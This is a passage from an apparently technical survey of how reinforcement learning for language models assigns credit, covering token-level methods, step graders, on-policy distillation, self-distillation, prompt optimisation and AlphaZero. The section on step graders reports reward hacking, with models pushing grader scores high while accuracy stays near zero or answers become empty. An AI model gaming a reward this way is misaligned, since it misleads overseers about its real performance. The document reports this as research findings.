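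Another option is to measure the value directly by stopping an attempt partway, letting the model finish it many times and counting the successes. This avoids a critic's bias but takes a lot of computation. At a success rate of one half, even 16 continuations leave a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and a long solution has dozens of places to test.

For agents, the environment has to return to the same state too. Feeding the same text back to the model does not undo changes to a database, as Zhang's distinction between replaying text and restoring an environment implies. Zhang also proves that the record of what an agent saw and did may not be enough to tell whether an action helped. Suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when a hidden fault is present, and every task succeeds. The log would be the same whether the restarts saved the tasks with the fault, or were unnecessary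 there and would have made the other tasks fail.

Some recent methods assign credit without estimating values, using evidence from the attempts themselves. They add no new source of feedback, so the limit of H(p) bits per attempt still applies, and any improvement has to come from using more of that information.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give more of the credit to tokens where the model was less certain. They measure certainty by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. For three tokens with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 in an attempt with a positive advantage, the method multiplies the advantage by 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71. The average multiplier is 1, so the method redistributes credit without changing the total. In an attempt with a negative advantage, the tokens with the largest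 gaps receive most of the penalty.

Across five training runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six maths tests was 36.0%, compared with 29.4% for GRPO. Average answer length also grew, from about 1,200 tokens to 3,300. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of better credit assignment.

### SAEPO and the contents of an attempt

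*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compares the model's internal activity during right and wrong attempts at the same question. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activity at each token as a few active features from a large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as volume or a Greek letter.

SAEPO measures how closely each token's features resemble, on average, those of tokens in the other correct attempts and those of tokens in the incorrect ones. The token's score is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by a factor that is smaller when the group is split unevenly between correct and incorrect attempts. SAEPO standardises the scores across the batch and adds them to the usual advantages. Like GRPO, it gets no training signal from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail.

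The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests and two programming tests.

| Model | Maths: GRPO | Maths: with SAEPO | Programming: GRPO | Programming: with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.6% | 38.7% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.4% | 50.0% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Base | 35.3% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 10.3% |

Finer credit does not always help. Zhao and colleagues also tested three earlier methods for assigning credit to tokens, using each model with both GRPO and a variant called GSPO. One method had a lower maths average than training without token-level credit in all six combinations of model and algorithm, another in five and the third in three. When the researchers reversed the sign of SAEPO's scores, the smallest model's maths average fell to 25.5%.

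The best evidence for SAEPO comes from small edits to finished attempts. A language model inserted one error into each of 304 correct steps, for example by changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, and the edited tokens' scores fell by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. Correcting an error in 120 other steps raised the scores by only 0.16 standard deviations. When the model continued from the edited text, an inserted error cut its success rate from 74% to 17%, and a correction raised it from 15% to 32%. The scores therefore depend on whether a step is right, but they change much less when an error is corrected than when one is inserted.

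SAEPO still rewards resemblance to successful attempts, whether or not that resemblance causes success. It tends to favour tokens about the subject, such as "volume", and to penalise connectives such as "if" and "so", although an argument may depend on them. Unlike the hesitation method, SAEPO doesn't hold each attempt's average advantage fixed, so it can change how much credit an attempt receives as well as how that credit is divided among its tokens.

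Sometimes the reward contains more information than training uses. An online shop's model might predict a product's weight, dimensions and whether it folds, with a separate check for each. GRPO adds the scores together, so a correct answer about folding can be penalized because the weight was wrong. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards separate. It uses the model's attention, which indicates how strongly each predicted value draws on each earlier sentence, to assign each reward to the relevant reasoning. This cut the relative error on weight by 5.7 percentage points compared with GRPO. Reading the attention required an extra pass through the model, which took about 13% of the time for each training step.

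### Treating a failure as a success at something else

The reward from a failure on a rarely solved task carries almost no information, but the attempt still shows what the actions led to. Hindsight relabelling, the method Abbeel introduced with his picture of a cherry-covered cake, trains on that outcome. The policy has to take the goal as an input. Suppose a robot arm should push a puck to point A but leaves it at point B. The learner stores the attempt as a failure to reach A, then stores a second copy with the goal changed to B, which counts as a success. With enough such copies, the learner can reach many points, some of them close to A.

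The extra information comes from seeing where the puck stopped. If it is equally likely to stop on any of 64 squares, its position carries 6 bits, while a reward for stopping on one particular square carries 0.12 bits on average. One episode can also be copied several times, with each copy using a different place the puck passed through as its goal.

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). In one task, a program had to turn a row of bits into a given pattern by flipping one bit at a time. A standard learner failed with more than 13 bits, but with relabelling it succeeded with 50, which have over 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

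A relabelled copy records what the policy did while pursuing a different goal, so the method works better with algorithms that can learn from stored data than with plain policy gradients. It can also introduce bias when chance plays a large part in the outcome. If a gust of wind moved the puck to B, the copy wrongly attributes the result to the arm. The method also needs interchangeable goals. Moving a puck to B teaches the arm nearly as much as moving it to A, but a failed proof of one theorem seldom proves another useful one.

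### Grading each step of reasoning

When a model reasons in words, the extra information usually comes from a second model, called a process reward model, that grades each step. Unlike Clay and colleagues' milestone scores, its grades can show where a solution went wrong.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known case for step grading in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems, and the researchers trained a grader to predict the labels. They then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the grader to pick one. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The experiment tested how well the grader chose between solutions, but did not use its grades as rewards for the model that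 wrote them.

DeepSeek tried step graders while developing R1 and decided against them. According to its 2025 report, steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labeling does not scale. The company also expected a model trained against a step grader to exploit it, and retraining the grader would take extra computing and complicate the process. It still thought step graders were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

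By 2026, step graders were widely used for checking, ranking, searching and reward training, according to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026). Later results support DeepSeek's worry that models would exploit them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on step-grader scores alone, and its scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way drifted towards empty or nonsensical answers with one grader and towards writing a single step and stopping with another.

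In Gernitis's experiment, by contrast, a step-by-step reward led the model to write more and more steps. The way a system combines the grades may explain the difference. Adding them up rewards extra steps, whereas using the lowest grade means that an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it. Rewarding only the change in an estimated chance of success would remove the incentives to add or avoid steps, because the changes sum to the final estimate minus the first, however many steps there are, as in potential-based shaping. The model could still gain reward by inflating the final estimate, so that value has to come from a reliable check of the answer.

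### A general-purpose model as the grader

A step grader needs training data for its subject. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026), Kwok, Li and colleagues instead use an existing language model without further training. They ask it to rate an attempt on a 20-point scale, then average all 20 scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, rather than taking the most likely one. If the model gives 15 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, the rating is 15.4.

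The finer scale adds information, but some of it is wrong. In one example, the researchers made 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect attempt at speeding up a database query. Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The averaged 20-point scores never tied, and favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times.

Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as rewards. In a simulated robotics task involving a ketchup bottle, the verifier estimated the progress so far at every step of each attempt. Adding these estimates to the ordinary reward cut the practice steps needed to reach a given success rate by a factor of about 1.8. The final success rate was 76%, compared with 69% without them. In mathematics, the verifier gave each attempt one score for the quality of its reasoning. This score can distinguish between attempts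 even when all their answers are wrong. With it, Qwen3-8B reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 10% fewer training steps.

In mathematics, the score applied to the whole solution and gave every token the same advantage, so the smaller gain there doesn't measure the value of dividing the reward. The robotics reward varied from step to step. But each step added the progress estimate itself rather than the change in it, so the reward lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. A robot could in principle earn more by hovering near the goal than by finishing, though the higher final success rate suggests this didn't happen much.

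Both efficiency figures measure training steps and exclude the verifier's computation. To rank a group of attempts, the method compares them in pairs, using some as reference points for the rest. Eight attempts with two reference points take 21 comparisons, and each comparison requires running a large model over two full solutions. This could easily use more computation than a 10% reduction in training steps saves.

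## What is gained by learning from written feedback or a teacher's judgement?

When a program fails its tests, the testing software usually reports what went wrong, but a pass/fail reward discards this information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error message that names the error (a division by zero), the line (73) and the input that caused the crash. If the program has 128 lines and could equally well have crashed on any of them, the line number alone carries 7 bits of information. By comparison, a failure at a pass rate of 0.25 carries 0.42 bits. The line that crashes isn't always the line with the mistake, but knowing it narrows the search.

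Turing's "unemotional" channels had the same purpose, and people rely on them constantly. *Against RL*, a post by Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, describes a team launching a product feature that few people use. The team asks whether it built the feature badly, whether anyone wanted it, and whether it ran slower in production than in testing. Earlier user tests have ruled out a poor design. The team learns a lot from this one failure, including which of its habits to keep, whereas a reward of zero would discourage all of them equally.

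### One coding attempt, trained two ways

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two pass, and one of the other six crashes on line 73. Plain reward training gives every token in the crashed attempt an advantage of −0.25, including those in the 72 lines before the crash.

Now suppose a second model, the teacher, is given the error message and the same attempt. At each position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. At the start of line 73, the learner had given 90% to the token that begins the division and 5% to "if", which would begin a check for zero. The teacher gives them 30% and 60%. The natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the learner's is −1.1 for the division and +2.5 for "if". Training uses these numbers as advantages, so it makes the division less likely and the check more likely. On most other lines, the error message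 hardly changes the probabilities, so the advantages are close to zero. This method works just as well if all eight attempts fail, when plain reward training would have nothing to learn from.

### On-policy distillation

The teacher doesn't have to see an error message. It can simply be a better model. In on-policy distillation, the learner (usually called the student) writes an attempt, and the teacher then reads it and gives its probability for each token. The advantage of the token *yₜ* at position *t* is:

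Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

Both probabilities depend on the problem and on everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the advantage is −1.4. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. The average advantage over the tokens the student might write is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so a policy-gradient update moves the student towards the teacher by reducing that divergence. Researchers call this divergence the reverse KL, because ordinary imitation minimises the divergence in the other direction.

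Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reward training is like playing games and being told only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. Step-grading models give similar feedback, but on-policy distillation can use an ordinary language model that hasn't been trained as a grader.

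One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

The teacher only has to read an attempt, which takes much less time than writing one. Training can also use unfinished attempts, since no final result is needed.

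### How large are the savings?

Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with further imitation, starting from a Qwen3-8B-Base model that had already been trained to imitate 400,000 solutions by a larger model and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. The company estimated that imitation would need about 2 million solutions in total to reach the same score. On that estimate, distillation took 9 times less computation if the solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if a teacher had to write them. Nobody ran the longer imitation, so both figures depend on extrapolating a trend.

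Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 developers to show that distillation can take less computation than reward training. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME, the developers reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reward training and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. In its own test, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rewards, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher with 7–10 times fewer updates and 50–100 times less computation, partly because distillation worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

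That last comparison leaves out the reward training that produced the teacher. Anyone starting without a teacher would have to train one first and then copy it. The experiment shows that most of the compute in reward training goes into finding a good policy, and that copying one takes little compute.

A teacher's feedback also contains much more than the right answer. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, and its AIME score still came close to the teacher's. In another test, training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Further training with the model's own earlier version as the teacher brought the score back up to 83% and improved its knowledge of the documents.

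*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation with extremely sparse feedback can do about as well as the full version, across several model families and in both maths and programming. This suggests that these gains don't all come from the number of tokens that receive feedback. If a few tokens determine whether an attempt succeeds, a student may need little more than good feedback on those.

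### The same model as its own teacher

The strongest models have no better teacher to learn from, so Hübotter and colleagues use one model as both student and teacher. In their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model first attempts a problem as usual. It is then given the problem again with feedback, such as the error message or a correct solution from the same group of attempts, and recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt. The advantage is the same difference of logarithms as before.

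In one example, the problem asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model wrote one. The feedback was "Don't include n." Without seeing a corrected program, the model lowered the probability of the code that set the end of the range and left most of its other probabilities unchanged.

The researchers tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Training and scoring used the same problems, and the unit tests used in training were a random half of those used for scoring. The figures therefore show how quickly each method learned these problems, and are weaker evidence of how well the training would carry over to others.

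SDPO can also work where the environment returns only a score, by using a successful attempt as feedback on the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, two models averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% in chemistry with SDPO and at most 57.5% with GRPO, but GRPO did better in biology with both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which often contained filler such as "Hmm" and repeated the same calculation.

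To separate the effect of the feedback from that of assigning credit to each token, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt. This version still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helps even without per-token credit. Per-token credit improved results further.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of feedback. After 60 updates, it was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick to the approach in that attempt.

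The clearest advantage over pass/fail reward came on problems the model almost never solved. On nine very hard problems, each method could make up to 2,750 attempts. SDPO, which updated the model's weights as it went, found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a running conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. After 321 attempts, SDPO solved one problem that neither alternative solved. Unlike reward training, SDPO could learn from error messages before its first success.

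On most of the hard problems, the model's first answers were always wrong, even when it was given feedback. It could apparently identify some of the errors in an attempt without being able to write a correct answer.

SDPO depends on this ability, which weaker models have less of. It outperformed GRPO by a wide margin with the bigger models and slightly with the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. SDPO also needs a fairly stable teacher. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, training eventually broke down, so the researchers made the teacher follow the student slowly. The student became more accurate than the original teacher had been, which suggests that the method does more than copy what the model could already do with feedback.

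### When moving towards a better teacher lowers the reward

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, found two weaknesses in SDPO's update. One is that it can make a student worse even when the teacher is better. They prove this with a choice among three actions, and the table illustrates it with made-up probabilities. In its idealised form, a small reverse-KL step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to a small power (here 0.1), then rescales the results to add up to one.

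| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After the reverse-KL step | After moving a tenth of the way to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 60% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 70% | 1% | 57.9% | 63.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 39% | 27.0% | 21.9% |
| Average reward | | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The teacher hardly ever chooses the mediocre action, so the ratio for that action is extreme and the reverse-KL step sharply cuts the action's probability. Rescaling then shifts much of the lost probability to the bad action, which the student already chose twice as often as the excellent one. Moving directly towards the teacher's probabilities avoids this because it produces a mixture of the two policies, whose average reward lies between theirs.

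Agrawal and colleagues call their method DistIL. It gets this behaviour from a different loss, the forward cross-entropy:

−Σ π_teacher(y) log π_student(y)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens at each position in the student's own attempt. The researchers prove that a small enough step improves the average reward whenever the teacher is better on average, provided the student can represent the change and the mix of situations it meets stays fixed. Samples from the teacher are enough to estimate the loss, so a person or a closed commercial model could be the teacher. In DAgger, the older imitation method that the title refers to, an expert likewise says what to do in situations the learner's own actions have led to.

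The other weakness is that SDPO can miss bad early decisions, because it updates each token using only the teacher's disagreement at that token. Suppose a student chooses an unsuitable algorithm on line 3, but the teacher doesn't disagree strongly until line 60, where the algorithm starts to fail. SDPO corrects line 60. DistIL adds the average disagreement over the rest of the attempt to each token's update, so the later disagreement also counts against line 3. This brings back some of the noise that per-token feedback removes, because the later disagreement also counts against a harmless choice on line 4.

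The table compares the methods after five hours of training on four science subjects, and after 80 updates on LiveCodeBench.

| Model and task | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, science | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

In programming, DistIL beats SDPO by much less than SDPO beats GRPO, so using the feedback seems to matter more than the choice of loss. A third experiment used 738 very hard maths problems with written solutions as feedback. GRPO left the models unchanged because no attempt succeeded. DistIL improved them, and on the 2025 AIME it beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

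### When the teacher is wrong

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can lower it only by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. This protects against exploitation of a flawed scoring program, but the teacher may assign high probability to a wrong answer.

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures. A teacher can give a high probability to a plausible but incorrect solution, or a low probability to a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar route. To correct for this, the method checks each attempt with a verifier, for example by comparing it with a known answer. If the attempt did better than its group's average, the student learns from the teacher only if the teacher rates the attempt as more likely than the student does. Otherwise, the student learns only if the teacher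 rates it as less likely.

A test of this method used a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The student averaged 46.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 42.7% before training. When answers were allowed to be longer, the same three averages were 53.7%, 50.9% and 45.6%. The method lowered the student's instruction-following score by 3.5 points, but ordinary distillation lowered it more.

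When every attempt in a group is correct, none is above average, so the rule counts them all as failures and trains the student away from the correct answers that the teacher rates poorly. The rule also discards misleading feedback without replacing it, so the student still has nothing to learn from when the teacher rates a mistake highly.

Other researchers soon combined the two signals in different ways. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher attempt each problem and checks its answers with the same verifier before deciding whether to use the teacher. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the verifier to select which failed attempts get guidance, and the teacher supplies token-by-token corrections. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the verifier's results to adjust how strongly the student follows the teacher on each group of attempts. All three use the reward to judge the outcome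 and the teacher to show how to change the text.

### Can a student outgrow its teacher?

With a fixed teacher, the training signal disappears once the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does, even if both still make mistakes. If the student is already better than the teacher, training it to match the teacher can also make it worse.

Learning from a teacher model can make a student model worse, even when the teacher scores higher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reward training. When its own earlier version was the teacher, the student lost all the improvement. It fell back to the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, although that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. This suggests that the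 larger model gave much the same token-by-token feedback as the student's earlier version, and that the larger model's higher score came from something this feedback doesn't convey.

They conclude that a useful teacher must reason similarly enough to the student for its feedback to make sense, and must have abilities the student hasn't already acquired from the same training. Teachers with additional reward training worked much better than teachers of the same size without it.

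The teacher's feedback also got worse as the student's text got longer. The researchers cut off long attempts at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher, presumably because the text had drifted too far from anything the teacher would have written. Training worked best with attempts of at most 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. Yet a teacher's help would be most valuable on long attempts, where a single reward provides the least information per token.

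### Reward for discovery, a teacher for transfer

If reward training is good at finding a policy and distillation is good at copying one, a lab should use them on different models. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) tested this for a lab that has a limited supply of checkable problems and wants to release a small model. The lab can use the problems for reward training on the small model, or on a larger model that then teaches the small one. In the teaching phase, the small model first imitated the larger model's solutions, then switched to on-policy distillation.

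| Student, teacher and test | Reward training on the student | Taught by the original larger model | Taught by the larger model after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8B teacher, MATH | 75.9% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8B teacher, AIME 2024 | 19.8% | 15.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 70B teacher, MATH | 59.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32B teacher, programming | 87.9% | 87.5% | 91.2% |

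Students taught by the original larger models did worse in every case than students trained with reward alone, even when the teacher was nine times the student's size. Teaching worked better than reward alone only after the larger model had itself been trained with reward. Both teaching stages also helped, since the first student's score on MATH fell to 77.6% without the initial imitation and to 76.0% without on-policy distillation. The imitation stage brings the student's writing closer to the teacher's, which fits what Li and colleagues found about compatibility.

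Reward still helped the student afterwards. In a version that held back half of the problems, the taught student scored 75.4% on MATH, and reward training on the other half raised this to 78.5%. The same number of updates on problems it had already seen gave only 75.7%.

Sang and colleagues therefore recommend sparse reward for models strong enough to discover better solutions, and a teacher's dense feedback for passing those solutions on to smaller models. Their comparison fixes the number of checked problems but not the amount of computation, and reward training takes more computation on a larger model, so a lab with plenty of problems but few chips might reasonably choose differently. The largest student tested had 8 billion parameters, and a lab's most capable model has no larger model to learn from.

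### Keeping lessons as text

All the methods so far use feedback to change the weights. Elicit argues that a learner should instead reflect on which changes an experience justifies, and that this will be hard while all its knowledge is stored in "opaque matrices". A lesson written in words is easier to inspect, correct or delete than one stored in weights.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves the instructions in a model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. The system tries a few problems, and a language model reads the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, then proposes revised instructions. If these do better on the same problems, the system keeps them and tests them on more. It maintains a pool of instructions that each do best on at least one problem, and usually revises those that do best on many. A version that always revised the instructions with the best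 overall score improved about half as much.

One task required a second search after the first had returned part of an answer. The starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. The final prompt added that the missing document often covers a broader subject than the first result. For example, if the first search finds the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the second should look for the region. A reward could have made such searches more common, but only after the model had made them by chance often enough.

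The table shows three of the six tasks for Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| Average of all six | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

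GEPA did best on tasks with a procedure that a few sentences could describe. It scored lower than GRPO on AIME, where knowing the procedure isn't enough. It used most of its attempts to choose between prompts and learned from only 79 to 737 per task. Written lessons can also be transferred between models, which weight changes generally can't. The instructions developed with Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points when they were reused unchanged.

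Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of learning in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a follow-up to GEPA that shares two of its authors. They alternated between revising a set of prompts with GEPA and making six reward-training updates with those prompts in use. On predicting the output of programs and on a hard version of HoVer, the combination needed a third as many updates to match the best result of reward training alone. In maths, reward training alone needed about 1.4 times as many updates as the combination.

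Tiwari and colleagues tested the new weights and the new prompts separately to see how much each contributed to the improvement. On the hard HoVer task, the combination scored 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for the new weights with the old prompt and 10.6% for the old weights with the new prompt. In maths, nearly all the improvement came from the new weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. They accept that changing prompts alone usually can't match training the weights.

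The model's weights changed less because the prompts held some of what it had learned. At the same level of reward, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower. This also left the model better able to learn a new task. After reward training on maths, a model then trained on the hard HoVer task fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there. A model trained on maths with the combined method learned HoVer nearly as well as one with no earlier training.

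Written feedback also helped when rewards were very rare. In a task that asked for a path between two points in a network, performance with reward training alone stayed near zero for about 250 updates. With the combined method, the feedback identified where each proposed path failed, and performance began to improve after about 50 updates. The early prompts solved only a few of the problems, but that gave reward training some successes to learn from.

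## Could an agent learn everything from reward alone?

Teachers, error messages and written lessons all add knowledge that a reward doesn't contain. Some researchers would rather have agents find things out for themselves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". People who object that rewards carry too little information are often arguing against a more extreme position than Silver and Sutton's, because the debate conflates three claims about reward.

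Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

In 2021, Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their example, quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), is an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to study the tides, persuade people to help and invent quarrying machinery. In a 2021 interview published by AIhub, Sutton said it was "not unfair"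 to summarise the hypothesis as the claim that an agent maximising reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent.

Neither hypothesis implies the much stronger claim that an agent learns only from reward. The pebble collector also sees beaches, waves and people, and can learn from what it sees.

At one bit or less per episode, an agent learning from reward alone could not learn how a city or a language works in any reasonable time. This doesn't contradict the reward hypothesis, because a number can rank outcomes perfectly and still be slow to learn from. It counts against the reward-is-enough hypothesis only if the learning has to be fast. Evolution selected only for reproductive success and produced intelligent animals, but it took hundreds of millions of years.

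### What an agent can learn from observations

The main reply to the critique is that an agent also receives observations, and can learn by predicting them. Imagine a robot in a building of 100 rooms, laid out ten by ten, with either a door or a solid wall between each pair of neighbouring rooms. There are 180 such pairs, so the floor plan carries up to 180 bits of information. One room contains a charging point, which is the robot's only source of reward. The charging point's location carries 6.6 bits.

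A robot that learns only from reward can wander for hours without finding its charger and learn little. A robot that also learns to predict where each door leads will learn the floor plan as it explores, whether or not it finds the charger. If both robots have learned to reach the charger, and someone then moves it and tells them where it is, the second can work out a new route at once. The first has to start again because it has learned only a series of turns that lead to the old location.

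Researchers call the second robot's knowledge a world model because the robot can use it to predict what will happen after each action. Using these predictions to compare actions before taking one is called planning. The reward still determines the robot's destination, but the robot no longer has to learn the building's layout from it.

Prediction also has drawbacks. Much of what a camera records is irrelevant to any task, and errors accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets all 20 steps of a sequence right only 36% of the time.

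Observations also don't show the learner which action to take. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton points out that a pupil who hears the word "Paris" learns what sound to aim for, but still has to discover which muscle movements produce it. His co-founder Khurram Javed adds that copying Sutton's exact mouth movements would probably produce a different sound. The learner therefore still needs trial and error, but it can judge each attempt by comparing its own sound with the one it heard, which gives it much more information than a pass or fail.

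### AlphaZero: one result per game, a target for every move

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its reward for each game was a single number, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. With three possible values, that number carries at most 1.6 bits of information, but AlphaZero gets a training target at every move.

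Its network looks at a position and produces a probability for each legal move, P(a), and a prediction of the final result, *v*. Before choosing a real move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search reached through move *a*, n(a) is the number of times it has tried *a*, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The search starts with moves that the network favours and shifts towards moves that turn out well. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in Q for every move on the way there. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules give the exact result.

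The table shows a made-up position with three legal moves.

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations that tried it | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 640 | 80% |
| C | 10% | 80 | 10% |

The network favoured A, but the search found that A leads to trouble a few moves later. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the share of simulations that each move received. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the network minimises:

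(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

The first term compares the final result *z* with the network's prediction. The second compares the search's shares π(a) with the network's probabilities, and has the same form as the loss for learning from a label. AlphaZero is thus its own teacher, much as a language model is in self-distillation, except that the teacher's advantage comes from search rather than from seeing an error message.

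A chess game of 80 moves, counting both sides, provides one result and 80 search targets. Identifying one move out of 32 takes 5 bits, so the targets contain up to 400 bits even if we count only the top-ranked move in each position.

These bits come from the search computation, not from the reward, and they add no new information about chess. The rules already determine the best move in every position, and a player with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play without any practice games. AlphaZero lacks that power, so it runs a limited search and trains its network on the results.

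AlphaZero shows that an agent can surpass people without studying their games. It doesn't show that an agent can do so from reward alone, because AlphaZero had the rules, which gave it a perfect model of its world. It could also practice much faster than a person. DeepMind's computers played its 44 million chess training games in nine hours, while a person playing ten-minute games without a break would need more than 800 years.

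### When nobody supplies the rules

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) had to learn its own model for the search. The model predicted only the rewards, final results and move probabilities that the search needed, not the next screen or board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari games. But it used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed.

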